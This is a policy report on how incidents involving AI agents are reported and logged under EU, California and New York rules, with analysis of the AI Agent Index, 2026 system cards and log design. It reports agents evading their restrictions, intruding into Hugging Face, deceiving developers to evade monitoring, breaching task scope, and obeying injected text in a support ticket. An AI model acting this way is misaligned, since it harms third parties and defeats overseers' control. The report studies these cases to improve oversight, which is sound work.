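The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue its guidance. The consultation on the draft closed that November, and the Commission still listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act.

The Omnibus has been in force since July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It postpones the start of the obligations for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

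Article 73 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, so the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems started more than a year before the main requirements for those systems. It may have little effect in the meantime, because the deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident and the duty to keep logs are both postponed. A provider may therefore not hear about an incident, or may have little to investigate it with. Authorities are unlikely to receive many Article 73 reports before December 2027.

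Pustozerova and colleagues also describe a change in who receives the reports. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models, instead of national authorities. This could help with agents, since the largest developers sell agents built on their own models and one office could compare their reports.

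### Commitment 9 and the chain of events

The duty for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Pustozerova and colleagues call Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. It also comes closest to requiring an account of autonomy. A developer that has signed the code must report the chain of events that led to the incident and provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form from November 2025 with fields that follow this list. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer updates its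 report every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A chain of events is roughly what an investigator would reconstruct from a trace. A developer describing the chain of events in an incident with an agent would find it hard to leave out that the agent took certain steps by itself. But the developer could easily leave out whose account the agent was using or which steps should have needed approval, because Commitment 9 is about the model and its outputs. The developer may also not know these details. It reports to the best of its knowledge, and if another company built the agent, that company chose the permissions.

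A recent case shows how unclear the threshold is. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave tips for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions. The researchers who uncovered this counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report.

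It isn't obvious that OpenAI had to file its report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that the case fits none of the listed harms well, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages is far from serious property damage. The Commission hasn't named the provision under which OpenAI filed. Hennis, who writes for a training company, thinks the code makes it easier to report in doubtful cases, because its signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. He also points out that the code covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. A near miss can require a developer to reassess its safety framework, but not to file a report.

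Euractiv reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the AI Office had received no formal report from OpenAI about a security incident called "RubyGems", though it knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI did inform the AI Office in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required the July report but may not require one for future incidents.

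The five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest the EU rules come to requiring a report because of what a system did, rather than the harm it caused. It covers cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), including by the model itself. An incident in which an agent copied its own weights to an outside server would be covered even if nobody was hurt, but one in which an agent ignored an instruction and edited a wiki might not be.

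### California and New York

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- harm results from a catastrophic risk
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

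The last is a behaviour trigger, since the developer must report the deception even if it caused no harm. It covers only deception of the developer, so an agent that openly ignores its limits or deceives only a customer doesn't meet it.

The law's definition of a catastrophic risk refers to autonomy. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways. One of these is carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A developer reporting such an event would first have to work out how closely people had been supervising the model, but the report needs only a short statement and the reasons the incident qualifies, so it could cover supervision in one sentence.

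New York originally went further. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of safety incident if the event provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The event did not have to cause any harm itself. The bill set the threshold for critical harm at a similar scale to California's.

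That trigger doesn't appear to be in the final law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, and the final deal used that law as its base, with a handful of additions. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, reproduces the required contents of a report, which are the same four items as California's. California's law has no such trigger. If a model there does something nobody asked for, the developer has to report it only if it also involved injury, a catastrophe or the deception of the developer.

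The additions concern how quickly incidents must be reported and who can report them more than what reports must contain. New York gives developers 72 hours, a fifth of the time that California allows, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Accounts differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to the governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. An announcement on the legislature's website, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, refers to a reasonable belief, which is stricter because a company can delay a determination. Members of the public can also report incidents in New York. This could be useful, since outsiders discovered the agents on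 the German wiki, but an outsider will rarely know what settings an agent was using.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents attacked another company without being asked to, probably fell outside both states' laws. No one was injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so a report would probably have been required only if the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the case to argue for stronger information-sharing requirements.

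### Should unauthorised behaviour be reportable by itself?

The main reason for a behaviour trigger is that authorities would learn of a problem before it hurts someone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how a hazard, meaning a flaw in the system, can lead to a near miss or a harm event once the system is in use. Luck may decide which. The agent that sent 40 rejection emails would have done real damage if the recruiter had been on holiday. A harm trigger would require a report only in that case, although the fault in the agent is the same in both.

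The Commission's draft gives the opposing argument that a high threshold filters out reports that need no action from the authorities. Agents constantly take unexpected steps, and most are trivial, such as opening the wrong file. If developers had to report them all, the serious cases would be hard to find.

A legal duty to report every overstep, with penalties attached, might also lead companies to look less hard for oversteps. People report their own near misses less readily if a fine may follow. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from incidents and hold companies to account. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff.

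These objections are strong against a trigger as broad as "unexpected behaviour", but weaker against a short list of serious acts, such as breaking into another organisation's system or disabling a safeguard. Such acts should be rare enough for an authority to read every report. But a behaviour trigger also needs a record of what the agent had permission to do. Without one, neither the company nor anyone checking it can tell whether the agent overstepped.

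### Reporting on cars does depend on autonomy

In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. Under the third amendment, in force from June 2025, companies must report a crash with driver assistance within five days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious. A crash counts as serious if someone died or went to hospital, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag went off. The threshold is lower for cars that drive themselves, and their minor crashes go into a monthly report. Reporting therefore also depends on harm, with an added condition about autonomy, so the data leave out cases such as a car running a red light without hitting anything.

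The 30-second window matters because automation can switch off just before a collision. In 2022 NHTSA found that in 16 crashes where Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, stopped controlling the car an average of less than one second before impact. A rule that covered only systems still on at the moment of impact would have missed many of these crashes.

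The other model is a recorder inside the car. UN Regulation 157 sets requirements for automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane and the driver must be ready to take over. Each car needs a device that stores:

- when the system was switched on
- when it was switched off, and whether the driver did this with the button, the steering wheel or a pedal
- when the system asked the driver to take over, and why
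- emergency manoeuvres, serious faults and detected collisions

Each entry has a date and a time to the second, and the device must hold 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. The device is meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment, and a few well-chosen events are enough for that. It doesn't record video, and its entries don't show why the car steered as it did.

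In October 2024, four of the US reports led NHTSA to open an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas. The reports described crashes in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility with the company's "Full Self-Driving" software on. Without a field for automation, these crashes would have looked like any others in the reports.

The data are much worse for comparing companies. In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned against ranking manufacturers on such figures. Tesla has many cars on the road with these features and receives crash data from them remotely, while another manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Even Tesla's data have large gaps. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and airbags go off in only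 about 18% of police-recorded crashes. The order also doesn't require companies to report how many miles people drive with the automation on, so the figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate. California's mileage reports cover self-driving test cars but not driver assistance.

Reports on agents would have the same problems with uneven data and missing denominators, and recording autonomy as "on" or "off" would also work less well for them. It works fairly well for a car because there is one set of controls, and a driver who takes the wheel takes over the driving. An agent may have twenty tools with different permissions. A user who approves one command controls only that command, and a second agent may meanwhile be deleting files under an approval she gave last week.

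The 30-second window doesn't work well for AI agents either. An agent could write a clean-up script on Monday, schedule it for Friday and end its session. If the script deletes the customer records on Friday, the agent will have been off for four days, so the accurate answer to the question on the crash form would be no.

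## What do system cards and other public documents say about autonomy?

System cards and product documentation have an advantage over news stories because they come from companies that know how their systems work. They give a fair picture of how much independence a product allows, but much less information about how much of that independence people use. This is partly because developers write most of this material before the public has used the product, and partly because the passages on autonomy often report capability tests.

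### How the AI Agent Index was compiled

The broadest survey of these documents is the AI Agent Index. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) published the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, as a public database of 67 deployed agents. They found that developers documented their agents' abilities and uses far better than their safety practices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer agents in more depth, with 45 fields for each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025.

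To find candidates, they put questions to three AI research tools, which produced 95 names. They compared the list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. An agent then had to meet three sets of criteria:

- Agency (all required). It works with little supervision, at level 2 or higher on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. It can pursue a broad goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls by itself. It can change things on a computer and choose its own tools, and it can adapt to new tasks.
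- Impact (any one). The product had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, the developer was worth at least $1 billion, or the developer belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies.
- Practicality (all required). The public can get it, a person with no engineering skills can use it, and it handles general tasks.

These rules exclude tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but include Claude Code because it can do general work through code. They also exclude agents that companies use only internally. Of the 30 agents, 12 are chat products with tools, five mainly operate a web browser or a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents to automate their own work.

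Seven of the authors filled in the entries, each covering the same fields for every agent to keep the entries consistent. A second person checked each entry, and the two disagreed on 37 of the 1,350. The authors relied on public information, opening accounts and trying demos where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the draft entries. Only 23% replied, and they gave substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

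An entry of "None found" means that the annotators found no public information about a safeguard or test result. The company may still have one. Staufer and colleagues use a separate entry, "None", where they could confirm that something doesn't exist.

### Autonomy levels by type of agent

The annotators assigned levels from documentation instead of running the test that Feng and colleagues had proposed, although Kevin Feng worked on both projects. The Index also defines level 5 more strictly, as leaving the user no means of getting involved, while the original scale still allows the user an emergency stop. For platforms, the annotators rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. The levels therefore describe how autonomous a system could be in theory, as does the OECD's question about the "maximum" level.

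Most products received a range. This table sets the AI Agent Index's summary for each type beside some of the individual ratings.

| Type of agent | Summary | Individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (12) | 1–3 | Claude Code 1–4; ChatGPT Agent 2–4; Perplexity 2, or 5 in its "Deep Research" mode |
| Browser (5) | 4–5 | Perplexity Comet 4–5; ChatGPT Atlas 2–4 |
| Enterprise (13), during design | 1–2 | Salesforce 1; HubSpot Breeze 1–3 |
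| Enterprise (13), once deployed | 3–5 | Salesforce 3; HubSpot Breeze 5 |

The summary makes the types look more distinct than they are. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both count as chat products and reach level 4, while a user can run the Atlas browser at level 2. Claude Code is at level 1 when it only draws up plans and at level 4 with automatic approval on, so its range of "levels 1 to 4" is correct, but readers can't tell from it which level applied in a given session.

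The most useful finding here is the difference in user involvement between the design and deployment of enterprise products. In HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to automate sales and marketing, an employee fills in a template with the agent's instructions and decides which tools it may use and which actions need approval. She makes nearly all the decisions at this stage. She then links the agent to a trigger, such as a change in a customer's record, and switches it on. The agent runs whenever the trigger occurs, whether or not she is at her desk. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

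In such a case, close human supervision happened before the agent did anything. The statement "An employee configured the agent" would be true in an incident report but would reveal very little about the run that caused the harm. Event triggers also fit awkwardly into the five-level scale, which defines the user as whoever issues the initial request. If an incoming email starts the run, the closest thing to a request may be a stranger's email. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms whose deployed agents often run on triggers with no person involved in the task: Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit.

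The Index has four more fields on control, which cover approvals, ways to watch the agent, ways to stop it, and usage statistics. Three agents that run in a terminal ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, and four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a "watch mode" in which the user can follow critical actions live. Ten show their actions in detail, and six show only a summary of their reasoning.

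The developers of 20 agents document how to pause or stop them. Four other agents (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) can act unattended but have no documented way to stop them. On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all the agents at once. These documents contain better information than the incident databases about who could have intervened, but they describe the product rather than any particular run.

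Public documents are less informative about whose authority an agent is using. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent identifies itself as an AI by default. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify that a request came from it. With the other 29, a shop trying to reconstruct a disputed purchase would have to rely on weaker evidence that an agent made it.

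### How much developers disclose about safety

Staufer and colleagues found that only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index have their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing was available for 23. The index also counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy". Of these, only the same four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself. The index's *Further Details* names the four but doesn't define "frontier levels", so the count of 13 is hard to check.

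The count of four agent-specific cards may be too high. In a case study, Staufer and colleagues count only two, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and the second doesn't appear under that name in the list of 30. Their sample entry for Claude Code cites the card for the model Claude Opus 4.5 for both the risks evaluated and the results.

Whether a card describes a model or an agent matters because the same model can run in products with very different tools and permissions. For example, HubSpot Breeze runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can test whether these models follow instructions, but HubSpot and its customers decide whether anyone approves the emails the agent sends.

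The project has published two figures for missing information. The February 2026 version of the paper and the University of Cambridge's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, report 198 empty fields out of 1,350. The version for a June 2026 conference and the project's website report 227. Both versions describe the same 30 agents on the same date, so the rise doesn't mean that developers became more secretive.

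The annotations changed between the two versions. For instance, the number of agents with known incidents went from five to eight. Empty safety fields rose only from 133 to 135, so nearly all of the net increase of 29 empty fields was in other categories. Staufer and colleagues had invited corrections, but a developer's correction would normally fill a field, not empty it. A stricter view of what counts as information seems a more likely explanation, though this is a guess. The reason matters little, since 15% of fields are empty in one version and 17% in the other.

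More importantly, the February version swapped the labels for browser and enterprise agents. The University of Cambridge reported that browser agents, the most autonomous type, had the most missing safety information (64% of fields), just ahead of enterprise agents (63%). But the 64% figure is 67 out of 104 fields, and with eight safety fields per agent, the 13 enterprise agents have 104 fields while the five browser agents have only 40. In the June version, chat agents still have the least missing information (44%), but enterprise agents have the most (66%), followed by browser agents (60%).

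### What the system cards of 2026 measure

More recent system cards contain a good deal about autonomy, although they use the word in several senses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a set of pre-deployment evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 puts its autonomy evaluations under automated AI research and development. These test whether a model could do the work of AI researchers, so they measure capability.

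Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separates capability from permission. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and the version for general use won't carry out certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But those safeguards limit the subjects the model may work on, and a separate setting determines whether a person has to approve each step.

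OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, shows how easily a model's capability can be mistaken for its autonomy in use. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity capability as "Critical", meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The rating describes what Astra could do "with the right tools and access", and a customer may give it neither.

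OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is closer to what an investigator wants, because it concerns whether the model stays within its authority, though the setting is still a simulation. OpenAI says it monitors all outside use of Astra with tools for signs of misalignment. The monitoring system inside the company alerts staff who can stop the work.

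The most relevant part of the card is an appendix from 29 September on "dots", a new agent product that runs on Astra. A dot is always on. It has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring jobs, follows up by email, text message and Slack, and often delegates work to further agents. A time budget guides how long it works. OpenAI tested several consequences of this design:

- More time. The model received simulated budgets of between four minutes and a year, along with a clock and a way to wait. When a warning prohibited an action, the model still tried to get round the restriction in 17.2% of runs with the four-minute budget and 15.0% with the one-year budget. OpenAI cautions that the lower figure may only reflect less effort, because the model spent less simulated time on its tasks in the one-year setting.
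- Changing permissions. In 49 trials, something changed partway through the task, such as the withdrawal of a permission. The dots adapted correctly in 45, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission.
- More tasks. Here the dots had to work out for themselves what they were authorised to do as one task followed another. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of the samples contained a breach of scope. With ten, 19.7% did. The breaches were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none was severe.

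The third result is probably the most important for anyone who leaves an agent running for weeks. If every task carried the same independent risk of a breach, the rate would have risen to between 14% and 17%, depending on whether one counts the first and last tasks. Most of the increase may therefore come from the larger number of tasks. If so, the time budget would be a poor guide to the risk unless one also knew how many tasks the dot had taken on.

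The appendix also describes a confirmation policy, which sets out when a dot has to ask its user for approval. OpenAI wrote the policy specifically for dots because they act on their own initiative. It revised the policy after red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, got dots to disclose sensitive information too readily. It then retested some of the scenarios, including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask for permission.

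These passages go well beyond capability to describe the product's rules and report tests of how well the agent follows them. But a time budget doesn't record use, and none of the figures could come from public use because OpenAI published them on the day it launched dots.

### Task length as a measure

The length of task that a model can finish is the test result that people most easily mistake for time unattended. METR calls its version the time horizon and calculates it in three steps. It first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks several times without human help. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time:

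chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and b is 0.7 (a value chosen for illustration). The model would finish half of the tasks that take a person five hours, but would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 41 minutes or less. Someone who needs reliable work would therefore delegate tasks much shorter than five hours.

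The formula doesn't account for how people use the model, and no user has to approve anything during the test. A model with a five-hour horizon could work in a product that stops for approval every 30 seconds. A longer horizon does make long unattended runs more attractive to customers, which is a good reason to publish the figure. But it is better evidence of what people may soon want to delegate than of what they delegate now.

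### What developers can't know at release

Effective autonomy depends on decisions made after the developer has written the card. A business decides what its agent may do and what triggers it, and users choose their own approval settings. The developer may also change the defaults, as Anthropic has for Claude Code. The Index's entry for Claude Code lists a permission requirement for running commands and editing files. This matched the defaults at the end of 2025 but would mislead a reader today.

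How much a developer can find out later depends on its place in the supply chain. OpenAI controls ChatGPT Agent's model and the software around it, and can see how people use the product. HubSpot controls the software that coordinates its agents, but customers design the agents, and HubSpot may see only part of what they do. Staufer and colleagues describe the resulting agent as a joint product in which neither side can fully see the other's contribution. The customer can't inspect the model, and the platform can't anticipate every use.

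The publication date is less of an obstacle, because a developer can amend a card after publishing it. OpenAI amended the Astra card on 9, 22 and 29 September, correcting some results and adding appendices. A developer that has data on actual use could add them in the same way, though the limits of usage measurements would still apply.

### The case for testing capability first

Developers have good reason to concentrate on capability before a release, because they have to decide whether anyone could do serious harm with the system. The least restrictive setting matters more for that decision than the average one, so OpenAI runs some of its safety tests on the model without the product's other safeguards. It warns that these tests are deliberately hard and that their error rates don't represent normal use.

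Testing the model is also efficient because almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this lets evaluators focus on a handful of systems. Some details are too sensitive to publish. OpenAI's card contains only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, partly because the full report could help attackers. Companies that sell enterprise platforms tend to publish security certifications and leave many of the guardrails to customers, who know their own business best.

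Leon Staufer, quoted by the University of Cambridge, objects that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". An agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also affect how safely it behaves, and tests of the model alone don't cover them. He seems right, since OpenAI's results on dots show that the rate of breaches depended on how many tasks the agent had been given.

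The arguments for testing capability also don't justify leaving out the settings. Approval defaults are hardly a secret, because every customer can see them on opening the product. A card could state the following for a named version and date:

- which actions need approval by default, and which of those approvals a user or an administrator can switch off
- how long the agent can run without human input, and whether a schedule or an outside event can start it
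- whether it can pass work to other agents, and whose accounts they use
- who can stop it, and whether they can stop a single run
- which of these settings applied in each safety test

The last item would take developers almost no extra work, since they have to choose the settings to run the test. It would let customers see whether the published results apply to the way they use the agent. OpenAI partly does this for dots. It states that in its tests of realistic office work, dots used their own confirmation policy and Codex used its default one. It reports a similarly low rate of severe misalignment for both, with dots at 0.84% on a set of deliberately difficult cases.

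## What do logs have to contain, and what do they contain in practice?

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to keep logs and companies to store them for at least six months, but it specifies almost nothing about what the logs must contain. In practice, agent software usually records which tools an agent called and when. It much less consistently records who approved a call, which permission covered it, and which person or agent asked for it. Even when all these details were logged, an investigator may be unable to get them because several companies hold parts of the log or because nobody kept it.

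### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

Article 12 is about how a provider designs a high-risk system. The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, the logging must cover events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification
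- post-market monitoring, in which the provider tracks how the system performs once it is in use
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in operation

Reconstructing who decided on an action is not among them.

The other two articles require providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep logs for at least six months. Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* states this limit for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page states it for deployers. A deployer must keep logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Banks store the logs with the records that financial law already requires them to keep.

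Pustozerova and colleagues point out that none of these articles prescribes fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A memory write is a note that an agent saves for use in later sessions. Suppose an agent misreads an email and saves the note "finance has approved all refunds under €500". It might then pay refunds for weeks because of that note. If the log has no entry for the note, an investigator will see only a series of ordinary payments. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide that matches engineering practices to the Act, also finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record.

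In the earlier example, an agent that ranks job applications sends 40 rejection emails one night from a recruiter's account. Its provider might think it enough to log when each session began and ended, which applications the agent read and what scores it gave. That log would omit the emails. A strict regulator could object that Article 12 already covers them, because unauthorised emails are plainly relevant to identifying a risk. That seems the more sensible reading, but the provider has to infer it from general wording.

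The Act's other requirements somewhat support the stricter reading. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Article 14, on human oversight, may also be a stronger basis than Article 12 for demanding useful records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal terms of the logging duty and still contain too little to support that oversight.

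These requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and not before December 2027. Nannini and colleagues note that a customer service agent becomes high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. Coding agents are not normally high-risk, so the Act doesn't require logs of their work.

### The duty to name the people who checked a match

Article 12(3) is more specific, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in street-camera footage with a police watchlist. For these systems, the log must at least contain:

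- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item is a rare legal duty to log human involvement. It follows from Article 14(5), which generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Because the Act requires this check, it can also require a log entry for it. Deployers of other high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people, but those people don't have to perform any particular check, so there is no fixed event to log.

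The names alone show little about how carefully the officers checked. Two officers may each have studied the images for ten minutes or clicked through in two seconds, and the log need not show which, because the list requires times only for the use of the system as a whole. An equivalent rule for agents would also have to link each name to an action. If an agent takes 200 actions in a run, the name of someone who approved one of them doesn't show whether anyone approved the other 199.

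### The logging standards

Technical standards could specify the missing fields. Judging by its title, the most relevant is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues listed it as a draft European standard (prefix "prEN"). They state its subject but do not mention any fields for autonomy or approvals.

A related draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, so a rule on recording approvals would fit there. In early 2026 it was still a working draft that had not gone out for public comment, and confidentiality rules prevented Nannini and colleagues from describing its clauses. There was therefore no public basis for assuming that it would include such a rule. The European standards bodies aimed to finish their work in the last quarter of 2026.

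A third draft, prEN 18228 on risk management, does require providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when identifying the characteristics that affect risk. But this is an assessment of the system's design, so it covers theoretical autonomy and adds no entry to the log of a particular run. Neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a formal category, which may make it harder to add fields that matter mainly for agents, such as delegation.

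The standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties, cites their lateness as one reason the compliance burden is heavier than expected. The postponement at least gives the standards bodies time to settle which fields logs must contain before companies have to comply.

### One log line, three explanations

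Suppose a company discovers that 8,000 customers have disappeared from its database, and the log of its maintenance agent contains this line:

```
2026-09-14 14:13:07 | agent: ops-agent | tool: run_sql |
command: DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01' | result: ok
```

This log line is fairly good because it includes the time, the agent, the tool, the full command and the result, but it still fits at least three accounts of what happened.

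In the first case, an engineer called Priya asked the agent to tidy up the database. The agent showed her the command, and she clicked "approve".

In the second, Priya was working with a test database on 20 August when she told the agent not to ask again about delete commands. On 14 September, a scheduled job started the agent on the real database. The old permission still applied, and nobody saw the command.

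In the third, the finance department had assigned a planning agent to cut storage costs. The planning agent told the maintenance agent to remove inactive customers, and the maintenance agent was set up to accept such requests without asking a person. Priya's team knew nothing about it.

The agent's effective autonomy was low in the first case and high in the other two. The remedies differ as well. The company might need a clearer approval screen, an expiry date on saved permissions, or a limit on which agents can give instructions to others. These fields would let an investigator tell the cases apart:

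| Field | Priya's click | Saved permission | Another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the run | Priya's request | Scheduled job | Planning agent's request |
| Approval of this command | Priya, 14:12:58 | None | None |
| Permission behind the command | One-time approval | Priya's rule of 20 August on delete commands | Rule accepting requests from the planning agent |
| Run that passed on the task | None | None | The planning agent's run, with its identifier |
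| Person behind the first request | Priya | Whoever scheduled the job | The finance employee who set the planning agent's task |

The log needs separate fields for who asked for the action and what permitted it. A single "approved by" field with the options "person", "rule" and "agent" couldn't replace the table, because more than one option can apply to the same action. For example, the planning agent's request might have been allowed by Priya's saved rule.

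The permission field also needs more detail than "allowed by rule", which would hide the fact that Priya had saved the rule while working on a test database. The log should identify the version of the rule in force at 14:13, since the company may have changed it by the time anyone investigates. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) similarly argues that, to check whether a deployed agent matches its documentation, the record of a run has to identify the model, the tool definitions and the versions of controls such as the approval gate.

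A fourth explanation is that nobody with authority asked for the deletion. The agent might have read a support ticket containing the words "delete all inactive customers" and treated them as an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two histories, one of how authority passed from person to agent and one of how information reached the agent. In this case the first history could look normal, so the investigator would also have to see what the agent had read before it ran the command. This is one reason Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to include the agent's full context, its memory and the origin of any data it retrieved.

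### What agent software records

Agent software records tool calls better than it does the other fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording how software runs, has conventions for generative AI that name the fields for model calls, tool calls and agent runs. Each basic entry, called a span, has a start and an end and can point to a parent span, the larger operation it belongs to. An engineer can follow these links from a database command back to the agent run that produced it. The conventions make prompt content and tool-call arguments optional because they may be confidential. Without the arguments, the example line would show that the agent had used `run_sql` but not that it had deleted anything.

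Logs record approvals less consistently. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that companies have built ways to restrict agents without matching ways to produce evidence. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can pause an agent so that a person can step in, but according to Zhang this leaves no verifiable history. Zhang overstates the general case, because Claude Code's documentation in 2025 already described an optional export of events that included each permission decision and whether it came from the settings, a one-time approval or a permanent one. If the company had turned the export on, such an event would show whether Priya had clicked to approve the action or her saved rule had allowed it.

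Coding agents pose a further problem because their work and its result are often recorded in different places. A code repository's history shows what changed, but not which agent session made the change or which tools it used. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose linking the two records with a signed statement for each finished piece of work. They work for JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases. The paper describes a design and reports no results from its use.

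Under their proposal, a session log must identify the session, the software that ran the agent and that software's version, and it must contain at least one event with a type and a time. The parent session and the identities of the agent and the model are optional. A log of the third case could therefore be valid without any record of the planning agent. The signed statement must name an accountable owner but can leave out the human reviewers, so the company would always know who was responsible but might not know whether that person had reviewed anything.

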